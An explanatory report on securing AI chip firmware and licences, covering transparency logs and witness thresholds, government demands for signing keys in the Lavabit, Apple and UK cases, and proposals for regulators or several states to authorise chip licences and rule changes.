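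Apple promised to publish the software for each logged release within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant update comes out, along with part of the source code. When Apple announced the service, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised the design but warned that outside review would depend on how much code the notoriously secretive company released. Apple has since provided tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

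### Who looks, and at which log

A public log can expose a secretly signed release, but it does not stop anyone from signing one. If devices accept unlogged releases, someone who steals the signing key can keep a release out of the log. If devices require a log entry, the thief has to leave a permanent record, but the release still works until somebody notices.

Unauthorised entries in a public log are easier to notice for certificates than for firmware. Google knows which certificates it has ordered, so it can recognise an extra one. A firmware entry is a hash, which means little to an outsider. The chipmaker can still discover that its key was stolen by comparing the log with its own list of releases, and a customer can spot a version that the chipmaker never announced. But a log would not have exposed the malicious SolarWinds or XZ Utils releases, because both were official. Finding a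 backdoor in an official release requires examining the software itself, ideally with reproducible builds to confirm that it matches the source code.

The operator can also cheat by keeping two logs. It could show a targeted customer a log that includes a malicious release and show everyone else a log without it. Each log would have valid inclusion and consistency proofs. The customer would detect this only by comparing checkpoints with someone else.

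Independent witnesses can make that comparison for everyone. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and co-signs only if the new log extends the old one. Devices accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number required matters more than it might seem. If devices need signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, the operator needs *k* for each log. The two groups must share at least 2*k* − *n* members, and any honest witness in both groups would refuse to sign the second log. The operator can therefore succeed only if every shared member is dishonest. With seven witnesses:

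| Signatures required | Smallest overlap | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Absent witnesses it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0 | None, and honest witnesses can be fooled | 4 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five of seven witnesses is a better choice than three of seven, with no more than two witnesses in any one country. ICANN's three-of-seven rule for its officers would fail here because the operator could show different logs to two separate groups of three honest witnesses.

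Web browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate and do not check that each one was included, as Adit Sachde explains in a personal blog post. They require promises from two logs, so that one dishonest operator cannot deceive them. A browser sees a great many certificates, but an AI chip might receive only a few updates a year and could check that each one was logged.

### An AI chip that requires a log entry

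The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) proposes web certificates that each combine an authority's signature, an inclusion proof and co-signatures from other parties. A chipmaker could attach a similar package of evidence to each firmware release.

The maker would sign the release and submit the hash of its manifest to the log, together with the chip model and version number. The operator would add the entry and publish a checkpoint, and the witnesses would co-sign it. The chip would then check:

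accept = valid maker's signature, **and** the inclusion proof leads from the manifest to the checkpoint's root, **and** valid signatures from the log and at least five witnesses, **and** version ≥ anti-rollback counter

The proof would take 640 bytes in a log of a million entries. If the log and five witnesses each signed with ML-DSA, their 4,627-byte signatures would add about 28 kilobytes.

This check belongs in the chip's permanent boot code, because otherwise a thief with the maker's key could log one release that removed the check and then sign others without logging them. Witnesses may close down or lose their keys during a chip's life, so the boot code could accept a new list of witnesses if five of the current seven signed it. Witnesses would have no say over what a release contains, but three of them could block every update by refusing to sign.

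The same rule could cover policy updates, with their full text in the log. Everyone bound by a limit of 64 chips per cluster could read it, and they could all see if one customer was given a stricter limit. This visibility would also make it harder to carry out a secret government order to sign a special version.

An **air-gapped site**, which has no internet connection, can use this design because the evidence comes with the update. Microsoft packages evidence this way in the preview of its Signing Transparency service, which returns a receipt containing the signed root and the path of hashes. An operator could carry the firmware and its receipt into the building on a USB stick. An inclusion proof doesn't expire, so a chip without a clock can check it, but the chip can't detect whether a newer release exists. The operator has to find that out elsewhere. An inspector could compare the firmware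 version in the chip's attestation with the current log.

Publishing an emergency patch can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Apple's rule offers a compromise by allowing a delay between logging a release and publishing the software. A chipmaker could log the hash immediately and release the code for outside review once most operators had installed the patch. If the witnesses run automatically, they could sign within minutes. An emergency exception that let chips skip the log would be a mistake, because a thief could use it too. Adding witnesses while keeping the required overlap would be a safer way to prepare for outages.

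Licences are harder to publish, because a list of them could reveal who owns how many chips and when their permission runs out. Hashing each licence would not be enough. An outsider could guess a serial number and a duration, hash the guess and look for a match. The licensing authority should add a random number *r* to each licence before hashing it:

entry = Hash(*r* ‖ licence)

The chip receives *r* with its licence and can check the inclusion proof, while an outsider without *r* can't test guesses. An auditor could get the *r* values in confidence. The number of entries would still leak information, since a sudden increase of 20,000 might coincide with a known delivery. To hide the number, the authority could collect each week's licences in a separate Merkle tree and log only its root. The chip would then need one proof that its licence is in the weekly tree and another that the tree's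 root is in the log.

A million chips with 90-day licences would need about four million licences a year. If the authority logged each one, the log would hold about 20 million entries after five years, and the proof would be 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. The public could not read the entries, so the authority or its auditor would have to compare them with the licences the authority meant to issue. As at DigiNotar, that comparison only helps if someone keeps doing it.

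### AI chip vendors in late 2026

No company that sells AI chips appears to publish an append-only log of its chip firmware. Nvidia comes close with a public service that, according to the IETF's wiki, lets anyone list releases and download a signed manifest with the expected measurements for a given GPU, network card or switch. Nvidia's attestation software also uses these manifests. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the software's results, which include whether it could fetch the manifest for the GPU's firmware and whether the version matched.

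The wiki describes no inclusion proofs, consistency proofs or witnesses. Nvidia could remove a manifest, or give one customer a manifest that nobody else sees, and the manifest's signature would be valid in either case. Outsiders could detect a removal by saving a copy of the list every day and comparing the copies, but this would not reveal a manifest sent to a single customer. Nvidia already has most of the data a log needs, so the remaining engineering looks modest.

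Apple and Google design AI chips mainly for their own use, and both keep logs for services that run on their own hardware. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the log for Google's Private AI Compute, a service similar to Apple's. However, according to Google's technical brief, its servers check one another against internal reference values, so outsiders depend on Google for that check.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to publishing all the binaries and applies its transparency rule to every component, "from firmware" up to the applications. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation from two independent vendors' roots of trust. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential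 AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines.

Apple said it would phase in these protections over the summer and publish the details later in the year. It did not specify in its announcement whether "all binaries" includes Nvidia's GPU firmware, parts of which Nvidia encrypts. Even a log of the firmware's hashes would let other Blackwell customers check whether Nvidia had sent them the same release it sent Apple.

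## Governments that demand a signature or a key: Lavabit, Apple and the UK

A public log can show that a company signed a release, but not that a government ordered it to. A government can order a company to hand over a key, which lets officials do anything the key allows. The US government demanded a key from the email provider Lavabit in 2013. A government can also let the company keep the key but order it to sign a particular item, as the US government demanded of Apple in 2016. Or it can order the company to stop offering a protection that keeps officials out. The UK's notices to Apple since 2025 have led the company to withdraw such a protection.

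### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small email service that Ladar Levison ran from Texas and marketed for its encryption. On 28 June 2013 a US magistrate judge authorised the FBI to collect one user's metadata, such as the addresses on emails and the times of logins, but not the contents of the emails. The court kept the user's name secret, but a failed redaction in papers released in 2016 pointed to Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency documents shortly before the 2013 order.

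Lavabit encrypted its connections with SSL, then the usual protocol for websites and email, so the FBI could read little of the traffic without Lavabit's private keys. According to the appeal opinion, *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the company had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported, for more than 400,000 users. A key that decrypted the target's traffic would also decrypt everyone else's, and whoever had it could impersonate Lavabit's server.

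Levison refused to help at first. In July he offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or whenever his schedule allowed, with daily updates for another $1,500. The government wanted the data in real time and could not check what he supplied, so it turned him down and obtained a warrant for the keys. The keys would also let the government collect other users' data, but the trial judge thought it reasonable to expect that it would not, and ordered Levison to hand them over by 2 August. He gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison provided the keys and shut the company down. The ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key* reports that he believed he could no longer present the service as secure.

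GoDaddy later revoked the certificate it had issued for Lavabit's key because someone outside Lavabit had the key. Browsers could then reject the key without Lavabit's help. No third party can do this for an AI chip, so if a court obtained a chipmaker's firmware key, closing the company would leave the chips without fixes but would not make them reject the key.

The appeal court upheld the penalties in April 2014 without deciding whether the law allowed the government to demand the keys. Levison, who had no lawyer at the first hearing, had objected in a single sentence that handing over the keys would compromise all his network's secure traffic. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the metadata statute did not authorise the demand, but the judges refused to consider this argument because he had not made it in the lower court. Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* therefore describes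 the ruling as less than it seems.

A judge can order a company to surrender an HSM or to use it, so keeping the keys in one would not have settled the matter in Levison's favour. A separate key for each customer would have helped more, because the order could then have exposed only one person's traffic, though Levison would also have lost his best reason to refuse.

### The software the FBI wanted from Apple

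In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone 5c that one of them had used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, made the user wait longer after repeated mistakes, and required someone to type each guess by hand. It ran only system software that Apple had signed, so even if the FBI wrote a version without these obstacles, it could not install it without Apple's signature.

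On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to supply such a version. The software had to disable the automatic erasure, accept passcodes electronically and add no delay between guesses. It would load into the phone's temporary memory and contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would not run on any other device. Apple could do the work on its own premises, give the FBI remote access and charge for its costs.

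Each guess took the phone's hardware about 80 milliseconds. Without the delays, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The phone's protection therefore depended on Apple's refusal to sign the software. The order was still much narrower than the one to Lavabit, because the FBI could not change the identifier without invalidating the signature.

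Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court weighed how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it was and whether the government needed its help. The government argued that Apple was closely connected because it had written the phone's software and still controlled what the phone would run. A chipmaker that alone can sign its firmware would face the same argument, and could hardly deny that its help was necessary.

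Apple replied that Congress had debated giving the government this power and had chosen not to. One of its managers, Erik Neuenschwander, estimated that the work would take six to ten people between two and four weeks. The government pointed out that this was a light burden for one of the world's richest companies. Apple's better argument was that the requests would not stop at one phone. Manhattan's district attorney said at the time that he had 175 Apple devices he could not open. Apple would have had to either rebuild the tool for each case or keep a dangerous tool that criminals and foreign governments would try to steal.

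Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so ordering it to write and sign software it considered harmful violated the First Amendment. The government answered that the code had a purely practical function and that nobody outside Apple needed to read it. American courts have treated published source code as speech, but no court decided whether that protection covers a signature on an unpublished tool. Apple arguably has a stronger claim over signing than over writing, since a signature is its statement that it approves the software. But the phone treats that statement as an instruction to run the software, which supports the government's argument.

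The government also raised the possibility of demanding Apple's key in a footnote to a March 2016 brief. It wrote that it had not asked for the source code and signing key because it expected Apple to find that "less palatable", but that handing them over, if Apple preferred, might mean less work for Apple's programmers. The footnote cited the Lavabit ruling, although that court had not decided whether the demand for Lavabit's keys was lawful.

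On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, had rejected a similar request about a drug dealer's iPhone, although the burden on Apple was smaller than in California. Apple could extract data from that older phone without writing new software and had done so in many earlier cases. Orenstein thought the government was using the All Writs Act to obtain a power that Congress had considered and withheld, and that Apple had too little connection to its customer's crime.

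Neither dispute set a binding precedent. The day before the California hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and withdrew its request. In Brooklyn, the government appealed, then dropped the case in April after someone supplied the passcode. The two magistrate judges had reached opposite conclusions, so it remains unsettled whether an American court can order a company to sign software against its will.

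### The UK's notices to Apple

Apple normally keeps a copy of the keys to customers' iCloud data, so it can recover the data for a customer or decrypt it when a court requires. Customers who turn on a feature called Advanced Data Protection hold the only keys to most of their iCloud data, so Apple cannot decrypt that data even when it receives a warrant.

Section 253 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to respond to this with a technical capability notice. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a notice obliges a company to be able to carry out later warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. It can also require the company to remove encryption that the company applied. The Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate,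 and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company can ask for a review and then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for surveillance cases.

The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice in January. According to the tribunal's summary in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the report said the Home Secretary wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users in other countries. A later court filing also described worldwide reach, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

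Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new customers in the UK. It said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. Apple did not have to sign any special software for the police. British customers without the feature used the ordinary system, in which Apple can decrypt most of their data. Withdrawing the feature did not satisfy the reported demand for data from users elsewhere, and Apple challenged the notice at the tribunal.

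Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, warned that a backdoor would violate Americans' privacy and give hostile states an opening, and President Trump compared the UK's demand to something one hears about with China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to IBTimes UK, the new order covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

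American pressure therefore seems to have protected Americans but not British customers. It also depended on Apple's home government, the US, opposing the UK's demand. An Nvidia customer in Europe or Asia could not count on similar help, because the US government has the strongest interest in controlling Nvidia's chips.

Much of the litigation has been about secrecy. In 2025 the Home Office asked the tribunal to hold a hearing without telling the public it was happening. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, and named the parties the following month. The UK's information regulator was more deferential in February 2026, when the ICO's decision in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) let the department neither confirm nor deny that it held information about a notice.

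On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple has received a notice. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the Home Secretary's evidence was thin. Her officials said they had looked for the source of the press reports and had not found it, but gave no details. They also produced no assessment showing that naming Apple in 2025 had done any harm.

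The ruling keeps the content of the notice secret for now and does not decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the open judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judgment also reproduces a letter from two members of Congress, who say that the UK let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but forbade it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The notice still stands, and British customers cannot turn on the feature, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

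### Laws that could reach a chipmaker

The UK's notices apply to telecommunications and postal operators, defined broadly enough to include online services. The definition probably covers a cloud company that rents out chips, but it might not cover a company that only sells them. Nvidia's position may become less clear as it runs more online services for its chips.

In the United States, the All Writs Act requires an existing court case, so it suits a demand about one suspect's chip better than one about a whole product line. The Defense Production Act of 1950 instead lets the president make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. Lawyers disagree about whether it can force a company to make something it does not already sell, such as firmware with a hidden function.

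In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using it to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later he instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which blocked it from certain military contracts. In August Judge Rita Lin found the designation illegal and noted the contradiction in treating a company as both essential and a threat. WYSO's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had a narrower case over a different procurement rule before the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September a federal appeals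 court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The reported rulings were about the blacklisting, so they leave open whether the Act could force a company to supply a product on the government's terms. They do show that a government has other ways to punish a refusal. One of the government's arguments would be stronger against a chipmaker. The government claimed that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models after delivery, but Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. Nvidia can still sign new firmware for chips it has sold, though it can't on its own install that firmware in a customer's data centre.

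Export controls give the US government a simpler form of leverage, since it can attach conditions to future sales or forbid a company to supply software. After the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, Google could not provide its proprietary Android apps and services for new Huawei phones, and updates for older ones depended on a temporary licence. A company can obey an order not to sign or supply an update without assigning engineers or hiding code in its products. The Chip Security Act, if it passes, would add tracking requirements but no power over signing keys.

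Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 reaches further into the supply chain than the UK's law. It covers companies that make components for equipment on Australian networks, and those that write or update software for online services used there, so it would probably cover an AI chipmaker. Agencies can ask for voluntary help or compel a company to use a capability it already has. The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval, can also require the company to build a new one. An employee who discloses a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

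The Australian Act also has a limit that the All Writs Act lacks. A notice may not require a company to build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, or prevent the company from repairing one. A weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person does not count as systemic if it does not put other people's information at material risk. A notice demanding a firmware signing key would almost certainly break this rule, because the key works on every chip of that model. Software locked to one device, as in the San Bernardino order, might be permitted, but Apple argued that the existence of such software endangers other customers, and an Australian court would have to decide how much risk is material.

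China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep it secret. Critics read this as an obligation to obey any demand. Huawei published an opinion from a Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, that Chinese law does not oblige equipment makers to plant backdoors. The 2017 law's wording is too general to settle the question, and no company is publicly known to have tested it before an independent court. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 more specifically requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the security services with decryption.

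The Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, offers Chinese companies some protection on paper by barring the officials who regulate commercial cryptography from demanding source code and other proprietary information. But it does not clearly restrain the intelligence services, and the state controls the stronger categories of cryptography that protect state secrets. Makers of digital products must also report security flaws to a government ministry within two days of learning of them, so officials could learn of a weakness before the maker has signed a fix.

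Each side suspects the other's companies of having already complied. According to TRT World, China's cyberspace regulator has asked Nvidia whether location-checking features could act as backdoors, and Nvidia denies that they could. In 1999, the discovery of a second public key in Windows, labelled "_NSAKEY", started rumours that the National Security Agency could approve its own Windows components. Microsoft denied the rumours.

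### Which defences stop an order

In American law, a company can defend itself against civil contempt by showing that it is currently unable to comply with an order. This defence is weak if the company made itself unable to comply after the order arrived, so the inability has to be designed in beforehand. A government can respond by demanding the missing capability, as the UK did when it demanded that Apple maintain the ability to read data under Advanced Data Protection, which Apple could not read.

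Chips are harder to change than cloud storage. If the permanent boot code requires a second party's signature, the maker cannot remove that requirement from chips already sold, even if a government later orders it to. A government can still make the maker leave the requirement out of the next model.

A rule that requires several people to approve a signature resists a court order only if the chip or the cryptography enforces it. If the whole key is in the company's HSM and the rule is a setting or a written procedure, a judge can order the company to change the rule. A US court could, for example, order ICANN's operator to open the outside officers' locked boxes. With a threshold signature, the company has only its own share of the key, so the court must pursue the other holders.

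The owner's signature in the Caliptra design works for a similar reason, and it protects a company that owns its chips. Someone who rents chips from a cloud company gets less protection, because a court can order both the chipmaker and the cloud company to sign.

Splitting a key among holders in several countries makes it harder to compel enough of them, but the holders need to be independent of the maker. A court that can order a company to act can usually make it instruct its foreign staff. Congress took this approach to customer data in 2018, when it required communications companies to produce data under their control wherever they store it. A chipmaker that split a key among its own offices in California, Israel and Taiwan would therefore gain less protection than one that used independent holders in those places.

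Allied governments may also act together. Suppose four of seven holders must sign, with three in one country and two in each of two others. No country can obtain a signature alone, but any two can. To prevent this, no two countries may have more than three holders between them. That requires at least six countries, because only one country can have two holders and the rest must have one each. This also prevents any two governments from blocking a signature, because blocking takes four holders too.

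Public logs don't prevent a company from complying with a government demand. If the iPhone had required software to be entered in a public log, Apple could still have signed and logged the FBI's software, and the FBI could still have used it. Outsiders could have seen a release that Apple had not announced and asked about it, but the entry would have been only a hash, so they could not have learned from it whose phone the software was for.

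A log matters more when the government also wants secrecy, as in the UK and Australia. If the chip's permanent boot code checks for a log entry, the maker can obey the order but cannot hide the release. No court appears to have decided whether a routine log entry breaks a secrecy order. A company in Australia could argue that skipping the log for every chip would create a systemic weakness, but that argument would be weaker against an order to skip it for one customer's chips.

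| Defence | Order to hand over the maker's key | Order to sign one release | Order to drop a protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key kept in the maker's HSM | Delays it at most | No defence | No defence |
| Separate keys for each model or region | Limits the damage | No defence | No defence |
| Chip also requires the owner's signature | Key is useless without the owner | Maker cannot comply alone | Protects chips already sold |
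| Independent holders in several countries | Maker has only one share | Maker cannot comply alone | Protects chips already sold |
| Chip requires a public log entry | Misuse becomes visible | Compliance becomes visible | No defence for future models |

The entries about chips already sold assume that the requirement is fixed in permanent boot code. That code would also constrain a government with a legitimate reason to change the chip, such as a court that had found a flaw in a licensing rule. Australia's ban on preventing repairs partly addresses this problem by stopping the state from keeping a security flaw open, but it cannot make a foreign key holder sign the patch.

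## Proposals for regulators or several states to hold AI chip keys

In the disputes with Lavabit and Apple, governments wanted keys, signatures or access that a company controlled. Researchers have also proposed giving governments chip keys, held by one state or shared among several. No government is publicly known to hold a key that AI chips need to run. The nearest working example is Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers buy licences that unlock features of Intel's chips (cited in O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

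### A regulator signs the licences

In Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing, a regulator holds the signing key and each chip has a copy of the matching public key. Each licence has its own serial number and allows one named chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. The chip checks the name, the serial number and the regulator's signature before it starts counting down the cycles.

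The chip has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse one forever. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 60 bits and a five-year working life, each licence would have to last a month, so the regulator might need a month to stop a chip. An owner could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before it sends more.

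Petrie doesn't say which body should approve licences, but he advises against chipmakers because they have a conflict of interest. A chipmaker might, for example, approve a questionable customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Chipmakers could still deliver approved licences from their own servers. To protect against the theft of a regulator's key, he suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence.

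Petrie's proposal stores the regulator's public key in the chip's firmware. This is a weakness because the chipmaker signs the firmware and can therefore replace it along with the key. Adding more regulators would not help. Even if five regulators guarded their signing keys in five countries, a single firmware release could replace all five public keys. The chipmaker might do this openly on its own government's orders, which would make a foreign regulator's licence key useless.

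### Keeping the key out of the chipmaker's reach

O'Gara and colleagues suggest storing the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. New firmware then couldn't change the key, but it might still skip the licence check, so the checking code has to be permanent too.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes checking licences entirely in the chip's circuitry, using thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block has the authoriser's public key hardwired into it, checks licences and controls an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Firmware only carries messages to and from the blocks, so new firmware can't bypass them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

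The chipmaker would still design the chip, so it could hide a bypass in the circuitry or leave the blocks out of its next model. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. He also suggests using different keys for different batches, to limit the damage from a stolen key. But every new hardwired key needs at least one new photomask (the stencil for printing a circuit onto silicon), so makers would probably change keys rarely.

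Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the licence key, and leaves fuller schemes for multi-party authorisation to future work. Each block on a chip generates a random number and needs a signed licence that matches it. Petrie assumes a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block each day, or two billion signatures a day. Officials could approve a list of chips, but automated systems would have to do the signing. If all the parties ran the same software, one flaw in it could defeat the requirement that they cooperate.

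A regulator could also countersign firmware, using the signature slot that Caliptra reserves for the owner. The chipmaker then could not remove the licence check by itself. But the regulator would have to approve every bug fix and employ people who could judge the code, which is a much bigger job than signing licences.

### Several states approve each rule change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to pair AI chips with a tamper-proof processor, would let several states sign that processor's firmware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, describes a multilateral process for deciding the rules and regular firmware updates that several parties sign. A footnote in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a similar idea, with signed messages from *N* of *M* "governors".

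The memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It also predicted chips so tamper-resistant that nobody would need chip registries or human inspections. Researchers quoted in Ansari's 2026 survey still called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven".

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a scheme in which major states or groups of states approve firmware updates. In the basic version, a firmware update is also a rule change, and every approver must sign it. The factory would load the approvers' public keys into the processor when it assembled the device. Updates would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, so that owners could not keep running old rules.

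Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimous approval because any approver can then veto a rule that serves another's political goals. It also makes the agreement harder to abandon, since no state can rewrite the rules alone. A state with its own chip industry could go back to making unrestricted chips, but this would take time and the others could react. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement could reassure a country that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, which might otherwise feel pressure to use its military advantage while it lasts.

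Requiring unanimous approval has two main drawbacks. Agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows, while the technology keeps changing. The rules can also be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Suppose three approvers want to limit training runs to 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations. The third will veto any limit below 10²⁸, so that is the strictest they can adopt.

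This assumes the chips start without a limit. If they leave the factory with a limit of 10²⁶, the approver who wanted that figure can veto every increase, and the most cautious state determines the rules instead. States would therefore have good reason to bargain hardest over the first version.

### Voting instead of vetoes

Under k-of-n voting, a rule takes effect once it has enough votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think a large multinational company might negotiate one too. They write that a state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to block a rule by itself, which is one too few. With seven votes and five needed to pass a rule, *n* − *k* is two. But if a state casts two votes against, the other five are enough. To block the rule, it needs:

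*n* − *k* + 1 = 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 votes

The slip doesn't affect the rest of their argument, but a government that relied on it in negotiations could accept two votes and find that it had no veto. The number of votes needed also limits how many states can have a veto at the same time:

| Votes needed to pass a rule, out of seven | Votes needed to block it | Most states that can each have a veto |
|---|---|---|
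| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the others could slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one country uses, perhaps to make that country share its technology. If this expectation is right, three major powers would reject a five-of-seven rule, because at most two of them could have a veto. Voting does let other states act against one that is gaining too much power. Governments might accept this if none knew which state that would be.

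Licences need a different threshold from new rules, because a licence permits something that a new rule would usually forbid. If every state had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down any chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of the major states, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. This protects well against abuse but makes enforcement weak. A state could go on licensing its own chips after breaking the agreement, and a thief would need only one state's key to issue licences.

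*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that one party to a treaty signs the operating licences for another party's chips. If two rivals each held the key to the other's chips, either could respond to a violation within days, but could also halt the other's AI industry over an unrelated dispute.

### Limits on future rules

Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. The simplest version makes updates optional, so that owners install only those that give them more freedom. For a numerical limit, the chip could do the check itself:

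accept the new limit only if new limit ≥ old limit

This would protect buyers from harsher terms after the sale, one of Stallman's complaints about trusted computing. However, approvers could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger or reverse a mistaken increase, and with optional updates they could not make owners install security fixes.

Aarne and Petrie think the ratchet makes most sense after a serious incident that convinces governments that AI is dangerous without making clear how dangerous. New chips would refuse all large workloads at first, and the approvers would add exceptions over time. Even this might not remain safe, because better algorithms could make computations below the original threshold dangerous.

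Other limits could ban certain kinds of future rule, such as rules that discriminate against a particular country. States without a veto would then have less to fear from being outvoted. But unfair treatment is hard to define precisely enough for a processor to detect. A list of workloads that chips must always allow, such as running models already confirmed as safe, would be easier to enforce, but nobody could remove a model from the list if it later turned out to be dangerous.

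### Loading the keys at the factory

These schemes depend on the factory loading the right public keys. Someone who replaced a state's key during assembly could cast that state's vote on every affected device. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body or its member states oversee production, with cameras and one representative from each major bloc on site. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the processors, and each production line's output would go to randomly chosen test centres.

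They also suggest detailed tests on about one finished device in a thousand, including imaging some of the chips. If a batch contains *m* compromised devices and inspectors test a random fraction *p*:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices, but only 9.5% for 100. This could deter someone who needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Inspectors could check the loaded keys on every device much more cheaply by requesting the keys' fingerprints, although a device with altered circuits could return false ones.

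Rival blocs might not trust a shared design. Each device could instead contain two processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor could not loosen the rules, because its output would no longer match the other's. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate an increase in security costs, for example from 5% to 10%. But either bloc could still secretly program its processor to give a different output on command, which would let that bloc lock the device.

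They also suggest that each bloc could make the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. They would not extend this to the processor, because a bloc could deliberately put a flaw in the processor's licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

### The case for one government

A single government could act without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose chips that need periodic authorisation from the compute provider. Owners would also need explicit approval to connect more chips or change how the chips operate. They suggest that treating advanced chips like fissile material might encourage China to do the same.

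The United States is the obvious candidate to hold the keys because it controls exports of the leading chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. If those chips had needed US licences to run, they would have stopped working when the licences ran out. A single authority can also decide faster than several, and the public knows whom to blame for a bad decision.

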